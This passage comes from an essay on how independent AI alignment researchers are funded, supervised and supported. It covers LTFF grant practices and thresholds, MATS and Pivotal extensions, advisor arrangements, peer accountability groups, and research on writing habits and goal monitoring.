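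Gleave and his co-authors recommend at least an hour every other week. Providing that would have taken one and a half times the LTFF managers' total time, even if they had read no new applications. That figure somewhat overstates the need, because some of the 263 grants paid for events, equipment or work that already had a supervisor. The midpoint call looks more feasible. It would have taken each manager about 29 hours a year, and could have revealed that a project had stalled or lost its purpose while three months still remained.

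Hiring more people to read applications was difficult. Bergal had tried bringing in managers she was less confident about, but their summaries sometimes missed a consideration that would have changed the decision, and she often couldn't tell without reading the whole application herself. Careful grantmaking and mentoring are therefore both limited by the shortage of experienced people, and compete for them. Bergal wasn't convinced that someone doing good research should take on a fund manager's duties.

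### What funders want from a solo researcher

The LTFF published several lists of fictional applications close to its funding threshold. These cases combine details from real applications and leave out much of what the managers knew about each person. They are still a better guide to the threshold than the successful grants alone, because they show where a slightly stronger or weaker application would have changed the decision.

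The 2023 list sorts cases by how much money the fund would need to raise over six months before it paid for them. With $100,000, it would have given $55,000 for a year of independent work to a highly recommended graduate with a doctorate in theoretical computer science who lived somewhere cheap. With $1 million, it would also have given $120,000 to someone with a doctorate in machine learning and a new approach to interpretability. A recent master's graduate who wanted $75,000 to work with a senior researcher was in the next group, at $5 million. Existing skill seems to have counted for more than guidance, but the cases differ in too many ways to separate the effects of the two.

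Linchuan Zhang, a manager who helped write the list, described one common kind of borderline applicant as a student in their last years at a leading university, or a recent graduate, who shows interest and above-average ability but nothing exceptional. Sometimes a prominent researcher is mentoring the applicant and likes the project, but the fund's managers don't. Zhang thought the median application of this kind fell just short of the threshold in the first half of 2023. More dedication, a stronger record or signs of unusual talent would have helped the applicant, while signs of dishonesty would have hurt.

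The standard seems to have been higher by November 2024. That month the Long-Term Future Fund published a list of close calls, including a request for $60,000 to continue six months of independent research on deception in language models. The applicant had published in major machine learning venues and had expanded a technical volunteering programme from 20 people to more than 150. Another applicant had a full-time job and wanted $6,000 to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. One reader complained that the list didn't show which requests had been approved.

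Funders are therefore choosing much like the employers in Teichman's interviews, who preferred people who needed hardly any supervision. The choice makes sense for a fund with three hours per application and no time for follow-up. It also means that successful applicants are less likely than average ones to go badly wrong, but this is a selection effect, which comes from who got in and not from anything the funder did for them afterwards.

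### Six months at reduced pay

A typical LTFF grant to someone new to alignment research was a trial of about six months, with the prospect of more money if the work went well. Six-month stipends varied widely in 2022 and early 2023, with one of $6,000 for someone starting a study group in Buenos Aires and another of $70,000 for an overview of current alignment research.

Managers often began with 70% of what they expected the person to earn for similar work in industry, so someone who could earn $150,000 would start from $105,000 a year, or $52,500 for six months. They made exceptions for need, location and track record. Grantees have to pay for things an employer would provide, such as health insurance, and Habryka thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more to cover them. If those costs add 30% to a salary, a $105,000 grant is worth about the same as an $81,000 salary.

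Besides saving money, the discount was Habryka's way of deterring people who would choose a grant over a job because they expected less supervision and thought they could get away with little visible progress. Lower pay was thus partly a substitute for checking, since people who mainly want easy money could earn more elsewhere. It doesn't help a sincere researcher who has spent ten weeks on a mistaken assumption, and researchers' published accounts of failed projects mostly describe sincere people. It may also deter good applicants with children or debts.

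### After the money arrives

The LTFF expected grantees to work full-time, about as hard as people in comparable organisations. Bergal and colleagues acknowledge that a grant comes without the office, operations support or security of a job. They describe how the fund chose grantees and set their pay in much more detail than what happened in the months afterwards, and they mention no regular calls with grantees or schedule of progress reports.

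Some managers did look back at their grants. A consultant funded to study American rules on prediction markets had to give a written report to EA Funds, the fund's parent organisation. More than a year after recommending the grant, Zhang was still "a bit confused" about how happy to be with the result. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, had not yet reviewed the outcome of a workshop he had funded a few months earlier. Such reviews come too late to change the project, though they might improve the next decision.

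Two changes under Bergal's leadership also reduced what outsiders could see. The fund stopped requiring managers to publish detailed write-ups, because they were overwhelmed with applications, and it let grantees keep their grants private. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees chose privacy. Bergal defended both changes as a way to make more good grants, and privacy probably did attract people who would not otherwise have applied. But publicly explaining a manager's doubts about a project helps the grantee and the next person with the same idea.

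More reporting to funders wouldn't necessarily give researchers more guidance. A student can tell a good supervisor that the last month was a waste, but a grantee who says this to the person deciding on their next grant may lose their income. Progress reports are therefore likely to make the work sound better than it is. A funder who wants an honest account could ask someone with no say over the money to talk to the grantee, which is one argument for outside mentors.

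### What a renewal decision can tell a researcher

A funder can tell a researcher to stop when a grant comes up for renewal. This process worked well in Turner's case. The LTFF gave him about $30,000 in each of 2020, 2021 and 2022, then $115,411 in 2023 for a team he led, and then approved the $220,000. Each renewal decision could draw on results from the previous grant. The 2022 money topped up a fellowship at an academic research centre, so the LTFF was not his only source of feedback.

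When the fund decides whether to renew a first six-month grant, it has little work to assess, and it is already too late to rescue work that has gone wrong. The fund's median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, and the average over its whole history was 54, so a grantee who wanted to avoid a gap in pay had to reapply after about four months. In the earlier calculation, if researchers took a wrong turn every eight weeks on average and had no other review, only 12% would still be on course by week 17. With a wrong turn every 26 weeks, about half would be.

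A refusal is also hard to interpret, because the threshold changed with the donations available to the fund. It was 2.0 until November 2022, rose to 2.5 when money became scarcer, and reached 2.9 by August 2023. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the higher standard adopted at the end of 2022 would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. One of the fictional cases from 2023 is a computer science graduate who had received money to learn about machine learning safety but had no substantial results, and who wanted $85,000 to switch to more theoretical work. The fund would have approved that request under its oldest threshold but not under the later ones.

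Applicants couldn't always tell whether the Long Term Future Fund had made a decision. In mid-2023 the fund put on hold roughly the lowest-scoring 40% of the applications that had cleared its threshold, while it tried to raise money. Someone who had applied at the end of April commented under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* that they had received neither a rejection nor notice of a hold.

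A supervisor who stops a project can explain what was wrong and suggest what to do next. A grantee who is refused without an explanation should therefore ask for one, and shouldn't treat the refusal alone as a judgment of the research.

### Short grants and long ones

Short grants limit how much money a funder can lose on one person, but they may also push researchers towards small, safe projects that can show results by month four. The best evidence on this trade-off comes from American biomedical science. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, with similar scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research.

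The two funders treat failure differently. An NIH grant usually lasts three to five years and pays for a particular project, and the money ends if the scientist doesn't win a renewal. HHMI pays for the person, who can change direction freely. Its appointments last five years and the first review is lenient. Anyone it drops gets reduced funding for up to two years. HHMI can't have picked its scientists at random, so the economists compared 73 of them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career awards, giving more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group. They measured how each person's output changed over time.

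The economists estimated that HHMI support increased a scientist's publications by 39%, and publications among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also produced 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. People taking larger risks would be expected to have more successes and more failures. The economists couldn't rule out that HHMI's selectors had spotted promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. HHMI's scientists also had more money and prestige, as well as more time.

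The HHMI scientists were all established, with laboratories, colleagues and a record of good judgement, so the result is weak evidence about a newcomer working at home. A five-year grant would have given rmoehn, who spent four years in Kagoshima following a mistaken plan, another year to continue with it. HHMI's scientists also received detailed comments from eminent reviewers, so they had both more freedom and better feedback. That combination is worth copying for grantees who have shown they can work alone. A funder could give them two years of money and have someone review the work every few months, without making their immediate income depend on each review. For a first grant, six months still seems reasonable, provided someone reviews the work before the fourth month. HHMI's gradual withdrawal of funding would be useful for grants of any length, because it would give grantees who are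 refused a renewal time to find other work.

### Where an individual can apply in late 2026

In August 2026 the LTFF's managers announced that they were stepping back and closing the fund, which had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million since 2017. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the fund's head wrote that other organisations now make many small AI safety grants, and that the managers had found work they thought more valuable. Another reason was that some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, had created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds, and he had begun to limit what he would consider. He described his departure as a matter of preference and thought the charity's caution was reasonable.

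EA Funds launched a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, on the same day. It accepts applications from individuals at any time and expects to make most grants below $150,000. It started with about $1 million and is trying to raise more. Its head, Lowe Lundin, works full-time, and EA Funds advertised for a second person to spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking. If Lundin spends half his time on applications and both work 1,800 hours a year, they will have about 2,340 hours between them, the same as nine part-time LTFF managers. Applicants should get more dependable replies, but each application won't necessarily get more time unless fewer people apply.

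The Transformative AI Fund also reverses a deliberate choice by the LTFF, which relied on people who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations. The LTFF's head believed that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views of a technical field. If he is right, the new fund's staff will have more time for grantees but be less able to find errors in an experiment. EA Funds says that a funder who has seen many similar projects can make introductions and warn grantees about what usually goes wrong. It doesn't promise regular guidance, and it expects most grants to yield little, with a few large successes justifying the rest.

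Most of the LTFF's remaining money was to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform introduced by Habryka (2026). Evaluators read applications and rank those they would fund. Donors then decide which evaluators to trust, or choose projects themselves. Donors who want the same project share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one is willing to pay up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the rest. Habryka expected donors to give between $15 million and $25 million in the first round. The platform's grants had been decided by mid-November 2026, and he plans a new round every three months.

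The application described in Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* is simple for individuals, who describe their work, how they would use the money, who is involved and some practical details, and can edit their answers after submitting them. The platform also acts as fiscal sponsor for individuals whose work counts as charitable. Its instructions include no promise of mentoring or review after the money is paid. Several donors may jointly fund one grant on the advice of several evaluators, so it could be unclear who should notice if the project stalls. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, so recommending a $40,000 grant earns $800, regardless of whether the evaluator has any further contact with the grantee.

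Lightcone Commons aims to announce decisions about two months after an application deadline and to pay within another month. A researcher on a six-month grant who relies on its regular rounds should therefore apply again by the halfway point, even earlier than under the LTFF. One reader objected that people might wait up to five months for an answer. Habryka replied that after the first round the wait would average about two months, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in 2027.

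The platform has a faster route that allows more guidance, in which donors give trusted people, called direct grantors, a budget to spend immediately and on their own judgement. Habryka hopes this will give the grantors time to get to know the people they fund. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* (2026) describes the approach of one grantor who finds applicants through the platform. The grantor usually has at least a short call with people before funding them, acts as "a helpful mentor rather than overbearing assessor", and has often helped projects with planning and contacts afterwards. The grants are mostly under $50,000, which suits individuals. But grantees can't demand this help, which depends on one person's habits and free time.

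Some funders attach practical support to their grants instead. Applicants to the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme can ask for any combination of a grant, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. The programme gives priority to people who want to work there in person, so a grantee would at least have colleagues nearby who might ask how the project is going.

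## Remote advisors and whether a grant should require one

Funders who don't have time to guide their grantees can ask someone else to do it. An advisor mostly reads and talks, so they can work from another country. The harder parts are finding a suitable person and knowing what they have agreed to do.

### How a senior name gets onto a grant

Applicants usually approach potential advisors themselves. In the 2023 grant report by Bergal and colleagues, Caleb Parikh of EA Funds recalled that before MATS began, newcomers often found informal mentors through cold emails or after meeting them at conferences. The report's one-line descriptions of several LTFF grants each name a senior researcher.

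| Grantee | Grant | Senior researcher named | Connection with the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | $32,000 for 4 months | Janus and Nicholas Kees Dupuis | Mentors during an extension of MATS |
| Max Kaufmann | $45,000 for 9 months | Owain Evans | Kaufmann would work with him and others |
| Alan Chan | $12,321 for 4 months | David Krueger | Host of a research visit |
| Amrita Nair | $5,000 for 3 months | Evan Hubinger | Proposed the experiment |
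| Gunnar Zarncke | $16,600 for a year | Steven Byrnes | Developed the theory behind the project |

Only one of these five descriptions, Feuillade-Montixi's, mentions mentoring. Hubinger had proposed the experiment Nair was working on, but he may not have agreed to discuss it with her. Dupuis himself had a $120,000 LTFF grant for a year of his own research, so an advisor doesn't have to be a professor or work for an AI company.

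Most of the fund's grant descriptions don't name a senior researcher, although some of those grantees probably had one. The descriptions also leave out how often grantees and advisors planned to talk and what would happen if the calls stopped.

A strong reference for an applicant's past work doesn't commit the referee to advising on future work. In March 2023, for example, the LTFF gave $167,480 to four people without established research records to continue a MATS project on detecting dishonesty in AI systems. Thomas Larsen, who assessed the application, wrote that strong references from Wentworth and from Colin Burns, whose method the team was extending, made him much more excited about it. Both references were for the work the team had done so far.

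None of the five descriptions mentions a fee for the senior researcher. The fund did pay for guidance directly when it gave Carson Jones $10,000 to spend up to a year helping alignment researchers improve through one-to-one conversations. Paying an advisor would add little to the cost of a grant. An hour's call every other week for six months takes 13 hours, or 26 if the advisor also reads for an hour each time. At an assumed $150 an hour, 26 hours would cost $3,900, or about 8% of a $50,000 grant. The fee probably wouldn't tempt the busiest researchers, but it would give the grantee grounds to complain when a call doesn't happen.

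### Mentors who stay on after a programme

The easiest person to ask is a mentor who already knows the work. According to an older version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, fellows who wanted to continue with their mentors had to secure their own funding midway through the programme and get approval from its executive. The executive would ask the mentor for an endorsement and usually follow it, and MATS expected funders to do the same. A mentor's opinion after a few weeks could therefore decide whether someone got a grant.

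MATS now pays for the extension itself. According to its announcement of the autumn 2026 programme, over 80% of fellows continue for 6 to 12 months with a mentor and a stipend of $7,680 a month, or about $46,000 for six months. MATS decides who continues based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review, so someone other than the mentor also looks at the work. An earlier MATS description put the share who continue at about 75% and estimated that extensions made up some 60% of all the time fellows spent in the programme, which implies an average extension of about 24 weeks after a 12-week programme.

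MATS supplies a large number of advisors compared with other sources. Its Summer 2026 programme had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. If 80% of those fellows continue, 96 people from that cohort will have a mentor for another six months or more.

Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship in London, offers something similar on a smaller scale. Fellows talk to an external mentor every week and also see a research manager, who helps them scope the project and resolve problems blocking it. Those with strong projects can get up to six more months of funding, mentoring and workspace. Pivotal accepted about 90% of extension applications in its last cohort before summer 2026. The figure for an earlier cohort was 70%, according to a notice from Harvard FAS Career Services, *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow, Senior Research Fellow*.

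Getting into the fellowship is much harder than extending it. Pivotal typically accepts around 3% of applicants, so even if every fellow applied for an extension, only two or three of every hundred original applicants would get one. If those who get extensions later do well, much of that will be a selection effect.

By the end of a six-month extension, a mentor has seen about eight months of a fellow's work and can give a far better reference than after the initial nine weeks. But the mentorship ends on a fixed date. A fellow who plans to continue alone should ask before then, while the mentor still remembers the project, for a regular call afterward.

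### Funders that ask for a mentor

In 2026 the philanthropic organisation Longview offered career development fellowships of a few months to a year for work on digital minds, meaning the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems. Most alignment projects would therefore not have qualified. Applications closed on 24 July.

The fellowships favoured applicants who had a mentor but didn't require one. Longview's *Request for Proposals* states that successful applicants will typically be degree students or people with an established mentorship relationship, and that their plans should "ideally" include mentors or advisors. It gives the example of a MATS fellow who wants to continue with the same mentor. Exceptional people looking for a new project or role could also apply, and the required documents don't include a letter from a mentor.

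Longview's research fellowships for people with a doctorate or equivalent experience express no such preference. They pay $55,000 to $150,000 a year for one or two years and aren't tied to a particular project. Longview asks about research plans only to judge a candidate's interest and promise. It may still require a fellow to have an institutional affiliation or to accept a placement it suggests. Longview prefers that people changing careers have guidance, and it gives more freedom to those who have already shown they can do research.

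The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety has had a stricter condition. Its terms, as quoted in comments on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, a 2024 report by MATS staff, required an advisor to confirm support for the student's work on existential safety. The student also had to send a progress report of about a page each year to keep the funding.

A signature is easy to check, but it doesn't show that the advisor will give useful advice. Academics have an incentive to say yes to any project that brings in money, as the researcher who posts as tsvibt argued in that discussion. This researcher knew about a dozen professors on the fellowship's list at least slightly, and guessed that perhaps one or two of them would gladly support truly exploratory work.

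A strict condition also gives grantees a reason to keep quiet and carry on alone when an advisor stops replying, because reporting it could mean losing the grant.

### A workable arrangement

Nobody has compared ways of working with an advisor in solo alignment research, so the following is a proposal. The example grantee has a 26-week grant and is trying to predict, from a language model's internal activity, when the model will agree with a mistaken user.

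Before applying, the applicant writes a two-page plan covering the research question, the closest existing paper and what it left undone, the first experiment, and a result that would show the idea is wrong. The advisor comments on the plan, then emails the funder to confirm that they have read it and will talk to the applicant for an hour every other Tuesday until the grant ends. The funder then knows what the advisor has promised, which a name on a form wouldn't show.

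The call with the advisor needs a fixed time, because people with nothing to show tend to put off asking if they are only invited to get in touch when it would help. rmoehn, for one, wanted a mentor who would set the structure.

The day before each call, the grantee sends the advisor a page that starts with the original question, so that both can see whether the project has shrunk. The rest of the page covers the latest results (including bad ones), any change of plan, and the decision the grantee most wants help with.

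The advisor and grantee also agree on dates to consider stopping, say in weeks 6 and 14. If the length of a question predicts flattery as well as the model's internal activity does, the grantee should drop the method in week 6 unless there is a good argument for keeping it. Week 14 comes shortly before the grantee has to apply for more money. The advisor can't end the project but can ask for a written reason to continue, since a weak reason is often easier to recognise in writing.

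If the advisor misses two calls in a row, the grantee asks whether the advisor wants to continue. If not, the grantee tells the funder, who keeps paying the grant and helps find another advisor. The funder should promise this at the start, or grantees will be afraid to report the problem.

### What an hour a month can catch

Many advisors will offer an hour a month, or six hours over a six-month grant. The advisor spends the first hour understanding the project, and the last comes too late to change it, so advice can alter the work in about four of the conversations.

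In an hour, an advisor can notice that a result is already known, or that the grantee's method is detecting the length of questions instead of flattery. The advisor can also compare the latest update with the plan to see whether the grantee is answering a smaller question than the one the funder paid for.

A remote advisor is unlikely to find a fault in the code. If a script puts the same questions in the training and test data, the result will look excellent and the graph won't show why. The advisor also won't learn of six failed runs if the grantee shows only the seventh. Nor can the advisor see that a grantee has stopped working partway through the month, and a cheerful update may hide it. Someone who reads the code or works alongside the grantee is better placed to catch these problems.

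In the earlier calculation, wrong turns came every eight weeks on average, and a perfect reviewer who looked every four weeks left 21% of the time wasted. A monthly advisor who had, on each call, an even chance of noticing a mistake would leave about 44% wasted in the long run. Talking every two weeks would reduce that to 28%, and keeping the monthly call but raising the chance of noticing a mistake to 75% would reduce it to 30%. A candid written update might raise the chance that much without taking another hour of the advisor's time. The percentages are assumptions, though, and nobody has measured how often advisors notice mistakes.

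### The argument over "no questions asked"

*Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) summarises 31 interviews with senior people in the field. Funders of independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants, but would rather see proposals within a few promising directions than many speculative new ones. The comments on the report also contain an argument about whether to fund newcomers without mentors.

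In the discussion that followed, tsvibt argued for moving a lot of money from existing research to talented newcomers who want to attack the hardest problems in their own way. Ryan Kidd, who co-wrote the report and made grants through the funding platform Manifund, was more doubtful. A commenter called Joe mostly sided with tsvibt.

The two main positions are closer than they sound. Kidd described the proposal as stipends of one to three years with "no questions asked", but in tsvibt's own example, a young person who wants three years to think about alignment from scratch asks for one year's salary and a re-evaluation before any renewal. Kidd didn't reject the idea, but wrote that even with much more money to give, it was "not immediately clear" to him that such stipends were right for people without adequate mentoring, useful feedback, research support or access to advanced models where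 necessary.

The case for long, lightly supervised funding assumes that existing approaches are inadequate. tsvibt thinks most alignment experts would have agreed a couple of years earlier that their own plans wouldn't work. He argues that researchers study today's language models because they can get results that way, like someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because they can't see anywhere else. Another commenter replied that useful discoveries often start with a simple experiment and a surprising result. Kidd agreed that the field should support new ideas, and pointed out that MATS had backed theoretical work by Wentworth and Kosoy. He also said that theory was particularly short of good mentors. If so, requiring an advisor would most often exclude the unconventional newcomers tsvibt thinks the field most needs.

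Another premise is that advisors' and colleagues' opinions pull newcomers back towards familiar work. Kidd suggested that a doctorate with a hands-off advisor could provide several years of freedom, but tsvibt thought this would suit only people who could ignore everyone around them, "especially including the person funding and advising them". Joe looked through the Buterin fellowship's list of professors and could recommend three or four for exploratory work, provided the professors agreed to the work's aims at the start and didn't demand publications. A grantee's advisor has less power than a doctoral supervisor, especially if the funder doesn't ask the advisor whether to renew the grant.

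The case for leaving newcomers alone also assumes that they can get enough feedback without an experienced guide. When a commenter asked how to check a theory of minds against reality, tsvibt recommended thinking about minds and introspecting. The commenter objected that their own brain constantly misled them. This assumption is the weakest part of the case, as rmoehn's shifting explanations of his own failure suggest.

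Yet tsvibt still sees a role for criticism and mentors. tsvibt's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (November 2025) tells newcomers to try to break alignment proposals, including their own, five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. It also advises mentors of very motivated people to give firm but abstract advice and nudge them only slightly. A climbing coach, for instance, might suggest trying a wider variety of moves instead of saying where to put a foot. tsvibt reports mentoring a number of people "with unknown success", so the approach has no results to support it yet.

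Refine, an earlier programme that tried to help people develop new approaches to alignment, offers a little evidence. Kidd said he would consider funding a new version. Joe thought Refine had done better than the person who ran it believed, because few participants in any such programme will find a truly new direction. Both tsvibt and Joe thought it was far too short. But Refine had no comparison group, so its results can't show whether more time or more guidance would have helped.

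One small funder described a more encouraging case in the discussion of *Alignment Fellowship*, a proposal to give about three people two years of money to work on whatever they see fit. The funder paid roughly $12,000 for a mathematician to study for about a year, and the mathematician went on to discover glitch tokens, odd fragments of text that make language models behave abnormally. But according to Bergal and colleagues, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins made that discovery during MATS. The case supports cheap early funding followed by a mentored programme with a research partner, and provides little evidence about years of working alone.

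### Newcomers and people with a record

Much of the disagreement disappears once newcomers and experienced researchers are considered separately. Kidd's doubts concern people who lack guidance and useful feedback, but someone who has already done good independent work has shown that they can find what they need. The LTFF gave Wentworth $180,000 for a year in September 2022 and named no advisor in its public description. Requiring Kosoy to have an advisor could have been absurd, because Habryka found nobody who could explain her theory simply. The American biomedical scientists who did well with long, flexible funding were also established researchers.

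tsvibt's case is about newcomers, however, and it is weaker there, since long funding can also prolong a mistaken plan. The proposed yearly re-evaluation would help, though a whole year is a long time to wait for the first serious criticism. A beginner can have three years of money and still talk to someone every two weeks.

For a first grant of six months or more, funders should therefore expect a newcomer to have an advisor, and help find one if the newcomer can't. It isn't worth requiring one for a short trial funded by a few thousand dollars. Kaufmann received LTFF grants of $7,000 and $20,000 before the $45,000 one that named Evans. Once someone has finished a project alone and other researchers have found it useful, the funder can drop the requirement and ask only whose criticism the applicant takes seriously.

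Newcomers with unusual ideas need an advisor who will test their arguments without insisting on a more familiar topic. The advisor could work outside alignment. tsvibt thought useful related work might come from mathematics and the philosophy of mind, and a logician can find a gap in a proof without believing the theorem will make AI safe. The advisor should have no veto over the grant, because otherwise funders would support only ideas the available advisors already like. One reader of *Alignment Fellowship* saw the same danger in letting a few respected researchers choose whom to fund.

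Any requirement to have an advisor will favour people with contacts. It will probably also make a funder's results look better even if the advisors do nothing, because strong candidates find advisors more easily. A funder could measure the benefit of advisors by offering a paid one to a randomly chosen half of its first-time grantees and having outsiders judge everyone's work a year later without knowing who had an advisor.

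Funders can also create more places to get advice. Longview's 2026 call invited applications from organisations that would give "otherwise independent technical researchers" office space, practical help and supervision. A newcomer could then apply to such an organisation without already knowing a senior researcher who has time to advise them.

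## Peer mentoring and accountability groups

Peer mentoring is regular guidance between researchers of similar standing. It requires no funder or introduction, so it is available to independent researchers who can't get a senior researcher's time. *Enabling more feedback*, by Frances Lorenz, describes how colleagues in an office run into each other at lunch and talk about half-formed ideas, whereas a solo researcher has to send out a draft, publish a post or schedule a call. Lorenz finds these alternatives "largely constrained and intimidating".

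### Deadlines, company and criticism

Groups for independent researchers often promise "accountability", which can mean reporting on goals, working side by side, or criticising each other's research. The difference matters to the grantee in the earlier example, whose method for predicting flattery actually detects long questions.

An accountability group can serve in place of a supervisor's deadlines, because the other members will ask a grantee whether last week's graphs are finished. This works even if the members know nothing about language models. However, members without that knowledge can't tell whether a graph measures the right thing, so they will praise the grantee for finishing it either way.

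In co-working, people do their own tasks at the same time, in the same room or on a video call, and hardly talk. It helps with deadlines and morale because it gets them to their desks and gives them company, but they don't look at each other's work.

Somebody has to read a researcher's work to find its flaws. Research criticism can correct errors, and it may help a researcher choose a problem or give one up. But it takes preparation and some knowledge of the subject, so it is the easiest activity for a group to drop in a busy week.

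Effective Accountability, a community for people with altruistic projects, holds free weekly meetings, open to anyone, where people set goals for the week and look for partners to report to. *Join my AI Safety Writing Group*, a notice from spring 2026, describes a two-hour video call. Members write quietly for the first hour, with cameras on or off, then share what they wrote and ask for comments on particular parts. The group also welcomes poetry and novels, so a member with a technical draft may get better advice on the writing than on the research.

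### What became of the alignment groups

The best-documented attempt to spread alignment research through local groups was MIRIx. It began when a few volunteers wanted to run their own versions of the workshops held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that worked for most of its history on the technical problem of making very powerful AI safe. MIRI reimbursed the organisers' expenses. A workshop could last several days, or it could be some friends reading papers, working at a whiteboard and going out to dinner. MIRI hoped to get more people thinking about AI safety and to find researchers it could invite to its main workshops or hire.

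When MIRI announced a guide for these groups in 2019, it said that a group in Irvine, California, was just starting and another in Seattle was restarting. MIRI discontinued the programme as of 2024. It had begun scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and moved towards communications and governance in 2023 (MIRI, 2024), so a programme meant partly to recruit alignment researchers was no longer much use to it, whatever the groups were achieving. MIRI ran a fellowship in technical governance in summer 2026 but has no plans for another soon, according to *Recommendations for people getting into technical AI*.

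MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide*, written for a programme that has since ended, recommends starting with one or two partners, because a larger group finds it hard to agree on a direction or even a meeting time. If the partners enjoy working together, they can invite three to six more people. At a typical meeting, everyone lists questions, splits into small groups for 45 minutes, reports back, takes a break and repeats the process. MIRI recommends that fewer than half the meetings, and ideally under a third, focus on existing material.

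That limit would rule out most reading groups. The AISafety.com Reading Group, for example, meets every two weeks to discuss papers and essays. It organises through a Discord server belonging to Alignment Ecosystem Development, whose volunteers maintain websites and other infrastructure for the field. A reading group helps members avoid rediscovering known results, but it doesn't examine their own work. A Discord server is useful for quick questions, though nobody on it is obliged to answer or to notice when a member goes quiet. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory that also covers online ones, labels each community by how active it is, which helps newcomers tell a quiet server from an abandoned one.

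In September 2022, Callum, the founder of the AI Safety Accountability Programme, set up a Slack group for people who were still learning. He had just spent a few weeks in Berkeley, partly on a machine learning course, and had found that "having people around works wonders for accountability and motivation" (*Getting started*). He provided a directory so members could find each other. He originally planned to split members into smaller groups for personal check-ins if more than about six joined, since people feel less accountable in a crowd.

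Independent researchers have often had to start the group they wanted to join. In *Looking for remote writing partners (for AI alignment research)*, a solo researcher in Japan, probably rmoehn, sought one to three other junior researchers to meet weekly by video, review outlines and drafts, and "keep each other disciplined". Each person would get 15 minutes. A researcher in London, who had spent nine months learning and then a few more working independently, offered to meet others in person for co-working and regular feedback. One reply invited them to a Slack group, but the link had expired. Another solo researcher asked a new support organisation for an online hub for people who have nobody telling them what to do. The organiser didn't know of one either, and created a channel on an existing Slack.

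A training programme solves the problem of finding peers. Former classmates, like the four from MATS who shared an LTFF grant, have already seen how the others work, and if they share a project, each has a reason to check the others' results. Wentworth's large estimated gain from working with Lorell also came from having someone in the room whose job was to understand the mathematics. Two people with separate projects have to make more of an effort to check each other's work, because neither suffers if the other's experiment is wrong.

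### Does reporting to someone help?

No controlled study has compared alignment researchers with and without a peer group. The nearest evidence concerns academics who weren't writing enough.

*Procrastination, busyness and bingeing* (Boice, 1989) reports an experiment with three groups of academics. The first group carried on as usual, saving their writing for long stretches of free time that seldom came. The second wrote for about half an hour a day and logged their time. The third did the same, but Boice also visited them twice a week, unannounced, to look at their charts and prod them to continue. According to Brian Martin's *Write, write, write*, the three groups averaged 17, 64 and 157 pages of new or revised text in a year, respectively.

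These figures have inspired much advice, but Sword (2016), in *‘Write every day!’*, reexamined Boice's papers and found the evidence much thinner than the advice implied. The academics Boice visited were ten chronic procrastinators he had picked from his own university. Their pages were rough drafts, and he published no data on whether they kept writing after the visits stopped. Nobody has replicated the experiment. Boice was also a psychologist who treated blocked writers, so his visits resembled supervision more than peer support.

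Boice had tried a harsher method in 1983. Academics who agreed to five writing sessions a week wrote $15 cheques to an organisation they hated, to be posted if they missed a day. They produced 3.2 pages a day, compared with 0.8 for people who wrote only when in the mood and 0.2 for people told to avoid all but essential writing. Each group had only nine people by the end, because 15 of the 42 volunteers had dropped out. Almost all who left blamed the nuisance of keeping records.

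Sword tried to get the same benefit from colleagues. She wrote every morning and met a partner once a week to exchange time logs, but his routine soon lapsed, and the meetings became "a morass of apologies and excuses" until they gave up. Several later partners dropped out too. Martin, who ran a writing programme for colleagues and doctoral students for a decade, found that many academics couldn't change their habits at all, although research students did better. That is mildly encouraging for new grantees, who are closer to students than to professors.

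A group should avoid prescribing one routine for everybody. Sword interviewed 100 successful academics and surveyed 1,223 other people, mostly academics who had come to her workshops. Only 12.8% of the successful academics wrote, or tried to write, every weekday, compared with 11.5% of the others.

Boice's page counts are a poor measure of progress in alignment research, because a grantee could write 157 pages about a method that detects long questions instead of what it was meant to detect. His surveys and direct observations are more useful here. They cast doubt on whether procrastinators report their working weeks reliably, so a peer group should ask to see some of a member's work rather than rely on the member's description of the week.

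### Evidence on tracking goals

*Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) combined 138 randomised trials with 19,951 participants. Each trial encouraged some people to monitor their progress towards a goal and compared them with people who monitored less or not at all. Most of the goals concerned health, such as losing weight or controlling blood pressure.

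The average effect on reaching the goal was 0.40 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person in the monitoring group did better than about 66% of the comparison group. The true effect may be smaller, since trials that find no effect are less likely to be published. A statistical correction for missing trials reduced the estimate to 0.19, which would mean the average person in the monitoring group did better than about 58% of the comparison group. Harkin and colleagues thought this correction was too large, and the average effect was 0.33 in trials with at least 35 people in each group.

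Monitoring progress had a larger effect when people did it in public (0.55) or reported it to someone (0.47) than when they kept it private (0.19). The effect was also larger when people wrote the information down. These comparisons are between trials that also differed in other ways, so they don't prove that the audience made the difference.

What people monitored made a difference as well. The researchers distinguished behaviour, such as eating snacks, from outcomes, such as body weight.

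| What people monitored | Effect on behaviour | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.79 | 0.14 (not reliable) |
| Outcomes | 0.17 (not reliable) | 0.62 |

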